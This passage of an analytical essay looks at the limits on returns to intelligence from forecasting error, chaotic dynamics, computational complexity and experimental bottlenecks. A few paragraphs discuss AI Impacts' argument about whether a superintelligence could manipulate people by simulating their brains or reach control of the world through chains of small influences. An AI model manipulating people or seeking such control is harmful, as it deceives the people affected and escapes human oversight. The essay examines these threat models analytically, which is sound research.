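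Small leads will be hard to detect. If scores vary as much as they did in Metaculus's spring tournament, about a hundred questions are enough to reliably detect a gap of five points, but a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650. The professionals could be slightly behind for several seasons before anyone could be sure of it.

Disagreement between equally accurate forecasters gives quicker evidence. If two forecasters give the probabilities a and b, the Brier score of their average forecast is lower than the average of their two scores by exactly

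((a − b) / 2)²

whatever happens. If a professional team says 40% and an AI says 60%, averaging them saves 0.01 points. Across many questions, two equals who often differ by that much can't both be at the ceiling, because a simple average of them does better than either. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may have made the same mistake. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, but all three probably relied on much the same published research.

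### Longer ranges and the effects of actions

Almost all of this evidence comes from forecasts a few months ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and the questions in the bot tournaments usually resolve within the season. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Alexander knows of one study of 25-year forecasts, and it covers only humans. He writes that the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast them.

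More time usually allows more chance events to affect an outcome, but irreducible error doesn't always grow with how far ahead a forecast looks. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling each month, and nobody can know more than this. It has a 92% chance of surviving four months, so the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.07. After 34 months, the chance of survival is close to 50% and the expected score is 0.25. After ten years, the chance of survival is only 9% and the expected score is back to 0.08.

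Some questions about the distant future may depend more on understanding than on luck. Alexander's example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He thinks this question has hardly any irreducible error, meaning that someone who understood both AI and economics extremely well could answer it with little uncertainty. This seems too strong, since wars, laws and elections before then will also affect employment. But if he is even partly right, greater intelligence could help more with such questions than with an election next month, for which polls already provide most of what can be known.

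An agent with a goal also needs to know what will happen if it takes one action rather than another. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters a year later. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, a forecast that the economy will be bad if a certain party wins may be correct only because a bad economy helps that party win, and the economy would have been bad whoever won. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see what difference it makes.

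## Limits from chaotic dynamics

Elections and wars are hard to forecast partly because nobody knows exactly what laws they follow. Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to forecast even for someone who knows their laws, because no measurement is exact and these systems magnify small errors. To count as chaotic, a system must also stay within fixed bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern. Chaos doesn't require randomness. A chaotic system started twice from exactly the same state would do the same thing both times.

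### The prediction horizon

Let δ be the error in measuring a system's present state. In a chaotic system, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Strictly, it is the long-run average growth rate of extremely small errors, and in a chaotic system it is positive. Let Δ be the error at which a forecast becomes useless. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

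T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If the error growth rate λ is 1 per day, a forecaster whose initial error δ is a thousandth of the largest tolerable error Δ can predict the system 6.9 days ahead. An error of a ten-thousandth of Δ extends this to 9.2 days, and a hundred-thousandth to 11.5. Each tenfold gain in precision adds the same 2.3 days, so doubling the first horizon would take measurements a thousand times more precise. A more intelligent forecaster may reduce δ by getting more out of the same instruments, but can't change λ, which is a property of the system.

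The review *Predictability* calls this formula too naive for realistic systems, partly because it describes infinitely small errors, while real errors are finite. Large errors usually grow more slowly than small ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore lets the growth rate depend on the error's size and adds up the time the error spends at each size. This usually gives a longer horizon than the simple formula.

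If small errors grow faster than large ones, there can be a firm limit on how far ahead a system can be predicted. Suppose an error takes eight days for its last tenfold increase, four days for the one before that, two days for the one before that, and so on. The total is less than 16 days, however small the initial error. Each extra digit of initial precision extends the forecast by half as much as the previous digit.

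### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) of AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, applied this reasoning to a simplified game of pinball. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks of radius R = 2 cm placed L = 5 cm apart. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance db. The ball then hits the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. If θ is the angle between the ball's path and the line perpendicular to the surface, the error in θ is db/(R cos θ). A bounce doubles that error in the ball's direction, and over the 5 cm to the next disk it becomes an error in position of at least

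2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 db

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the ball ten times more precisely would add only about 1.4 bounces. With a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the player could predict about three bounces. With one accurate to an atom's width, a million times better, the player could predict about 12.

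Heninger treats an atom's width as the limit of precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. But the principle allows finer precision for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball travelling at a metre per second, it becomes important only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. If the player could reach that precision, and if the ball and disks were smooth enough for it to matter, the limit would be about 22 bounces. Heninger's figure of 12 is therefore too low as a limit for an arbitrary intelligence. His main point still holds, because precision ten million times better adds only about ten bounces.

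### From pinball to superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that some abilities have low ceilings. By a superintelligence they mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every measurement, theory and calculation contains some error, and thermal noise and quantum effects mean that nobody can remove all of it.
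2. In a chaotic system, these errors grow exponentially until they are large enough to matter.
3. Reducing the initial error extends the forecast only logarithmically, so no intelligence can reliably predict such a system far ahead.
4. Without better predictions to plan with, intelligence is much less useful.
5. So chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

The first three steps are sound for a system that the agent only watches. The fourth is much weaker because it assumes that an agent needs to predict a system in detail to achieve its goals. Heninger and Johnson also expect that intelligence would still have plenty of room to improve on humans at many tasks.

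Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) extends the argument to human brains. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they estimate that small errors in predicting them grow appreciably in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. A superintelligence could not then manipulate people by testing messages on a simulation of them and choosing the one that worked best. Heninger and Johnson say it is still an open question how much chaos in neurons affects what people do.

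Even a thoroughly chaotic brain can still be predictable enough to manipulate. We can predict that a hungry person will eat lunch without knowing which neurons will fire, and fraudsters deceive people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts suggests checking the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, but had not done so when it published the argument. Chaos is a problem for plans in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, and a long chain of consequences ends with the AI in control of the world, because the outcome would depend at some point on details that nobody could predict.

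AI Impacts also discusses a related argument by computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world still takes skill, and that chaos lowers only the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. The Swedish data are weak evidence either way, since voters and company boards also choose people for qualities such as charm.

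### Two weeks of weather

The weather is probably the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts were limited to about two weeks. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described how errors in small features could grow rapidly and spread to larger ones, so that any error, however small, would ruin a forecast after a finite time. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it resembles the 16-day example above.

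Later estimates are slightly longer. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that if forecasters cut today's errors in initial conditions tenfold, useful forecasts outside the tropics would reach about 15 days. Experiments that compare two nearly identical runs of a detailed model give about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Actual forecasts have improved roughly linearly. Heninger and Johnson guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power is being applied to an exponentially harder problem.

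Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Lorenz and others had doubted that forecasts could rely on past data alone, and one estimate was that this would need 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate applies only to forecasting by finding a past day almost identical to the present one. Neural networks need far less data because they learn general rules for how weather changes.

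It is less clear whether these networks can also forecast further ahead. The strongest claim that they can comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly made slight adjustments to the starting state so that the forecast fit better. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, and they cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. In 61 cases that Vonich and Hakim optimised over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days.

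Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting states, so these were not real forecasts. Their result suggests that good starting states exist, but a forecaster would have to find them from the observations available at the time. The adjustments to the starting states may also have corrected for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

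In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast cut it by 87%. Since such different changes all produce good fits, a good fit doesn't show that the starting state was the problem. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere, because they can't separate real correction from overfitting.

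### Whether the models contain the butterfly

Long forecasts from neural networks are weak evidence about the limits of predicting the atmosphere if the networks don't reproduce how errors grow in it. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the networks trained on real weather or on a climate model's output showed the rapid growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show. When trained to run backwards, the same networks predicted the past with some skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states.

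Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted them about seven times better than networks trained on everything, but lacked the butterfly effect. They also ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, which move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Errors in the 1-hour version grew most like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. This comparison is harder to interpret than the artificial one, because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and its errors accumulate.

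A network may therefore forecast well partly because it has learned the average effect of small processes without their capacity to amplify errors. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine models for a year and found that the stable ones remove noise added to their inputs. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Errors in these models spread to larger scales as they should, but the models reproduced the fast early growth of the smallest errors poorly. Chen and colleagues used a single starting date, so the test needs repeating with others.

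Vonich and Hakim suggested in 2025 that small errors in the real atmosphere may have little effect on large weather patterns, as the networks predict. That is possible, but a network can't test this if its data left out the small processes.

### Plans that avoid the chaos

Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic, so their success depends on skill, and the 12-bounce limit on prediction hardly affects it. In other domains, an intelligent planner can likewise choose a plan that reaches its goal without depending on anything unpredictable. For example, a farmer who installs irrigation no longer needs to know whether it will rain in August.

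This reply works for any goal that has at least one predictable route, which probably includes most ordinary goals. People have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox in a world full of chaotic systems, so chaos does not make planning futile in general. Finding a predictable route may take intelligence, and the returns to intelligence may be high there. The reply doesn't help when the goal is the forecast itself, such as predicting the temperature in Paris at noon a month from now. It also doesn't help when every available route is chaotic, as for a pinball player whose opponent has removed the ramps. An agent might also change the rules or the machine, but that possibility belongs in the discussion of rich domains.

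### Steering with small pushes

John von Neumann hoped that people could control unstable systems, including the weather, with small, well-placed disturbances. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued in 1985 that von Neumann was mistaken because small disturbances in a chaotic system lead only to other chaotic motions. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) then showed how to control a chaotic system with small disturbances.

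Their method relies on the infinitely many repeating paths that a chaotic system typically contains. Each path is unstable, so the system drifts away from it, but sooner or later the system passes close to it again. The controller picks a path, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes a small adjustment on each cycle, in proportion to how far the system has strayed, to push it back. It can work out what it needs from past measurements, without the system's equations. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), experimenters have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of circulating fluid and a chemical reaction. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies chaos control to keeping a spacecraft in orbit.

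Pinball shows why feedback is so effective. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by five, so keeping the error below 2 cm for 100 bounces without touching the ball after launch would require an initial precision of about 10⁻⁷² metres, which is physically impossible. If you can measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it with a magnet, you need a precision of only about 4 millimetres, whether for 100 bounces or a million. You have to learn about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5) about the ball's position per bounce. A fairly simple machine could do that, and a much more intelligent one would hardly do better. Returns to intelligence still level off, but at a point where success is almost certain.

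Feedback can make a goal achievable despite chaos if the agent can keep watching the system and act faster than errors grow. It can't help someone who gets only one throw of the ball, or who loses contact with the system. Ott and colleagues point out that the wait before the system comes near the chosen path can matter, and that noise can knock the system away again. The agent also needs enough force to move the system. Cloud seeding can slightly influence rainfall, but AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would mean adjusting the inputs daily, and nobody has the instruments or the energy to do that for a whole continent. Persuading another person is easier, because the persuader can watch the other's reaction and change their approach mid-sentence.

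### Averages and slow patterns

Many chaotic systems have stable statistics, so a forecaster can say how often it rains in London in July without being able to say whether it will rain there on 14 July next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might predict these statistics better than people do. Such statistics are enough for an engineer designing a bridge to survive the worst wind in a century, or for an insurer with thousands of policies, but not for a couple who want to know which day will be dry for an outdoor wedding.

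Some slowly changing patterns, intermediate between daily weather and long-run averages, stay predictable after the details are lost. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only these patterns, because fine details are neither predictable nor needed two weeks to two months ahead. They report that it performs about as well as the leading physics-based system, run by the European weather centre ECMWF, and beats it on several measures five to six weeks ahead, well beyond the two-week limit for day-to-day weather. A better forecaster can gain a lot at this range by working out which patterns are still predictable.

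The statistics can be unpredictable too. In some chaotic systems the averages drift chaotically, and in others the long-run behaviour depends on tiny differences at the start. Heninger and Johnson point out that even the distribution of outcomes then can't be predicted, although some patterns may still be predictable, such as how energy in a turbulent fluid divides between large and small eddies. A planner who needs the averages to hold for decades, such as someone building a reservoir, is relying on the system having neither problem.

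## Limits from computational complexity

An agent can have all the information it needs and still fail because working out the answer takes too long. A delivery planner may know exactly where every customer lives but have far too many possible routes to compare. Computational complexity theory is the study of how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem.

### Polynomial and exponential cost

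Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of customers on the round. The number of steps needed to solve the problem is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if it grows by a constant factor, such as 2, each time n increases by one. The table shows the largest problem a computer could solve with 10¹² steps and with a thousand times as many.

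| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | about 31,600,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 |

Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in computing adds about 10 to the problem size that a 2ⁿ search can handle, and a millionfold increase adds about 20. If an agent's only advantage over us were that it thought a million times faster, it could handle problems of size 59 where we can handle size 39.

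Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how much computation they require. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Strictly, the classes describe puzzles on ever larger grids, since an ordinary Sudoku has a fixed size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly settled whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe they differ. If they do, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

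### The shortest tour and a short enough one

The travelling-salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Ten cities have 181,440 possible tours, and twenty have about 6 × 10¹⁶. A method from 1962 avoids trying them all, but still takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities.

That result concerns the exact optimum. An agent might need only a tour within a fraction of a percent of the optimum, or one short enough for its purpose, and these can be far easier to find. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* describes how long each stage took in a 2024–2025 search for the shortest tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Keld Helsgaun wrote the leading program for finding short tours, a heuristic that usually finds good answers but doesn't guarantee them. An hour after receiving the data, he had a tour only 0.09%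 longer than the optimum. He found the optimum the next day, but proving that no shorter tour exists took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

Much larger problems show the same pattern. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks the best known tour of 1,904,711 towns and other places around the world, which is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. Between September 2003 and October 2025, people using ever better programs and computers shortened the record by about 1,530 kilometres, or 0.02%. The latest improvement was 44 metres. For 1.33 billion stars, University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* reports a tour within 0.38% of the optimum. *POPMUSIC for the travelling salesman problem* found that the running time of one well-known heuristic for finding near-optimal tours grows almost linearly with the number of cities.

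A travelling salesman who is satisfied with a tour 5% longer than the shortest one gains nothing from finding a shorter tour than that. But some goals require the best solution. If his tank holds just enough fuel for the shortest tour, finding a tour that is good enough is exactly as hard as finding the shortest one.

These results also depend on the cities being places on a map, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Hardness of Approximation* (Ngo, 2006) points out that if the distances can be any numbers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a tour of length zero exists. In that case, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the optimum unless P = NP. For distances on a map, a method from the 1970s guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one. On real maps, practical heuristics come about a thousand times closer to the optimum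 than that, but there is no proof that they always will.

### When guessing is the best guarantee

For some problems, even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. Suppose your friends send you a long list of demands about whom to invite to a party, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or don't invite Carol". Each demand names three different people, and you meet it if at least one of its three parts holds. Meeting as many demands as possible is a problem called MAX-3SAT. If you toss a coin for each person, each demand has a one in eight chance of failing, because all three parts have to fail, so you meet 7/8 of the demands on average.

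Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee meeting more than 87.5% of the demands by any fixed margin, even when some guest list would meet them all. Choosing guests by coin toss, which Håstad calls the "random mindless algorithm" in *Efficient approximability of CSPs*, already meets 87.5% on average. So unless P = NP, the most brilliant planner restricted to polynomial-time methods can't promise to meet 88% of every possible set of demands.

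He proved a similar result about equations. Take a large set of statements about unknown whole numbers, each involving three of them, such as "the sum of x, y and z is odd". If all the statements can be true together, the elimination method taught in school quickly finds values that satisfy them. If a small fraction of them are wrong, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy much more than half, which is again what choosing by coin toss achieves.

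Both theorems show that more intelligence cannot give an agent a better worst-case guarantee. Neither limits how likely the agent is to achieve its actual goals, because an agent that only meets ordinary guest lists may do far better than 7/8.

### The argument for a low ceiling

Ramez Naam, whose doubts about METR's chart appear above, has used complexity to argue against a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. He points out that a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet chemists still struggle to model molecules because the computation required grows so steeply with a molecule's size. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, has argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people will never run out of work. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*,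 a post on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues more generally that complexity is a better guide than intuitions about intelligence to what AI can do.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructed the argument from computational complexity in *Complexity no Bar to AI* to attack it. According to this argument, most tasks that matter to an agent are NP-hard or worse, and nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger cases than its rivals and gains only slightly greater rewards, which have small effects in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks every premise is doubtful or false.

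He first distinguishes worst cases from typical ones. Programs routinely solve huge practical problems of the same kind as MAX-3SAT. One planning program solved a problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses (the equivalent of the demands above) in 14.5 seconds. This objection is strong where nature or business supplies the problems, but weak where an opponent chooses them. A code with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, all equally likely. If an attacker who tries keys one by one gets a thousand times more computing, the defender can cancel the gain by adding ten bits. The blog Computational Complexity coined the word "Optiland" for this situation, and its post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that advances in AI and computing have delivered most of the benefits of P = NP while codes stay unbroken.

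An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern's best example is the US National Security Agency, which reads encrypted messages by bugging computers intercepted in the post, tapping cables, and stealing keys. Its goal is to read the messages, so it doesn't have to solve the mathematical problem that protects them. The objection is convincing in general, but it works only if an easier route exists, and finding one is a different skill from searching faster.

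Gwern next argues that two agents can differ enormously in speed even if the computation they need grows at the same rate with problem size. Better code and specialised chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, which he thinks would let an agent handle problems several times larger. As the table above shows, this depends on the type of problem. A thousandfold speed-up multiplies the size of a solvable n³ problem by ten, but raises the size of a solvable 2ⁿ problem only from 39 to 49. His objection therefore only slightly weakens the original argument when the search is truly exponential. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems efficiently, since they would only need better heuristics than ours.

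Gwern also gives this reply to the claim that small advantages bring small rewards. Machines don't play chess or Go perfectly, and the general versions of those games are probably even harder than the problems in NP, yet machines now beat the best human players. Gwern adds that a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its planning would gain a lot, because its profit margin is only a few percent. In the Korean example, though, only 0.09% was left to remove after an hour. Larger savings would have to come from messier problems, with delivery windows, traffic and late orders.

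Finally, he argues that small gains compound and that software can be copied. Even minds no better than ours at any algorithm would transform society if billions of them ran on cheap computers. He is probably right, but that effect would come from the number of minds, and it doesn't show that a single mind would gain much from becoming more intelligent.

People who agree that the original argument fails still disagree about how much complexity theory can tell us. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that it has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Gwern's essay, *Complexity no bar to AI*, calls complexity "a decent heuristic", especially when it measures how hard it is to approximate the answer in an average case. The commenter's view seems better because it correctly suggests that good delivery routes are easy to find and well-designed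 codes are hard to break, while the worst-case classes group the two problems together.

### Protein folding

Naam gave protein folding as an example of an exponentially hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the sequence. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1998 computer scientists proved that folding is NP-hard in a simplified model, where the protein is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid and the best fold puts as many pairs of water-repelling beads as possible next to each other.

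In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted most of the structures in CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median error in backbone position was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold is consistent with the theorem because it solves a different problem. The theorem covers every possible chain, but evolution has mostly kept chains that settle reliably into one shape. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories worked out over decades, and it compares related proteins across species instead of searching through shapes. The comparison helps because a change in one amino acid often accompanies a change in another that touches it. AlphaFold does noticeably worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it predicts the finished shape without explaining how the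 chain gets there.

The complexity result for protein folding was correct, but it is bad evidence for a low ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. A forecaster who relied on it would have greatly underestimated how much a better method could do. However, AlphaFold also depended on experimental data. Nobody could have trained it in 1950, however clever they were, because no laboratory had yet determined the structure of a protein.

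### Whether better ideas change the exponent

Faster hardware and more efficient code speed up a calculation by a constant factor. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, that only slightly increases the largest n that can be solved. A better algorithm can help much more if it changes how the number of steps grows with n. The determinant of a 13-by-13 grid of numbers is a sum of more than six billion products, but Gaussian elimination finds it in roughly 1,500 steps. As the grid gets larger, the number of steps grows polynomially, while the number of products grows faster than any exponential.

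The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published competing proofs of a conjecture that implies no such shortcut exists, at least among methods built from additions and multiplications. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, proof-checking software accepted Anthropic's version, but no human mathematician had checked it. If the proof holds, no amount of intelligence will produce a method of this kind that computes the permanent about as fast as Gaussian elimination computes the determinant.

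Matrix multiplication, the main operation in running AI models, is an intermediate case. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ steps. People gradually lowered the exponent over more than fifty years, and in October 2026 OpenAI claimed that it could be brought arbitrarily close to 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹². Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that a second OpenAI paper, from November, claims that no exact method can go below 9/4. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims instead that the best exponent is 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paper has a partial machine-checked proof. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* says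 the result still awaits independent review and won't immediately make computers faster. If OpenAI is right, the returns to further thought about this exponent have fallen to zero after being large for half a century.

Some ideas fall between these cases. Verifying the Korean tour took 44 years of processor time, while verifying a much smaller tour of 49,687 British pubs had taken 250 years. The team saved time by spending longer on each branch of the search, which reduced the number of subproblems from 557,271 to 2,121. But the researchers say they may have been lucky with the Korean map, and a few examples aren't enough to tell whether the exponent changed.

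Even the 2ⁿ at the start of this section may not be a permanent limit for NP-hard problems. Researchers had long assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps needed to decide whether all the demands in a problem like the party can be met must grow exponentially with the number of people. In October 2026, according to Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. A few days later the same blog discussed the result on the explicit assumption that the proof was correct. If, for illustration, the number of steps were 2^√n, a computer that could manage 2⁵⁰ steps would solve problems of size 2,500. A thousandfold increase in computing would raise that to about 3,600, a gain of 1,100 instead of the 10 it would bring under 2ⁿ. Refuting the hypothesis might not bring such gains at any size people care about, because the hypothesis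 concerns how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit. Similarly, Basu and Sabin quote a cryptographer who says that a proof that P = NP would make almost all codes breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

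## Limits from physical action and experiments

After an agent has worked out what to do, somebody or something still has to do it. Cells take days to grow in a dish, concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, and people take time to decide. A cleverer plan can't make up for these delays in the short run, so they limit how much extra intelligence can add.

### Amodei's five factors

In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggested treating intelligence as economists treat labour, land and capital. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much if it has run out of planes. He proposed asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" and looking for the inputs that run short once intelligence is plentiful. These are complementary inputs, things other than intelligence that a goal also needs. He lists five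 factors that limit or complement intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Animals and chemical reactions run at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.
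- **Constraints from humans.** Laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments all slow things down, and an agent that respects them can't simply push past them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit what intelligence can achieve at first. Later, he expects intelligence to provide more and more ways around them, though never around physical laws. He rejects both the view that superhuman intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

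For biology, he guesses that AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. One of his reasons is that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. It could also mean that successful researchers get better laboratories and more money. His other main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Some of that delay had nothing to do with intelligence. Biologists worked out what the system did for bacteria by matching its DNA to that of viruses, and they first had to sequence enough viruses.

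Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because some experiments must follow others. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, because many lines of research can run at the same time. He therefore thinks the length of the longest chain of experiments matters more than the total number of experiments.

### Amdahl's law and a vaccine

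Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. Let s be the share of the original time that nothing can shorten, and let k be the factor by which everything else gets faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If 20% of the time a process takes cannot be shortened, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 3.6. Making the rest a hundred times faster raises that factor to 4.8, and no further speedup can raise it above 1/0.2, or 5. A faster process also raises the chance of success for an agent that has a deadline.

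Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how small a share of development time design can take. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and within two days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's sequence.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
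| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and emergency authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

A mind that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342, or 0.6%. But the design took only two days because researchers had already spent years learning how to hold the spike protein of related viruses in the right shape. Intelligence had large returns in that earlier work, which the 342 days do not include.

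The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. The researchers then had to wait for people to catch the virus. By the final analysis 196 had caught it, 185 of them in the placebo group. Far fewer cases would have shown that the vaccine worked. If it had been useless, there would have been about a 1 in 50,000 chance that at least 19 of the first 20 infections would be in the placebo group.

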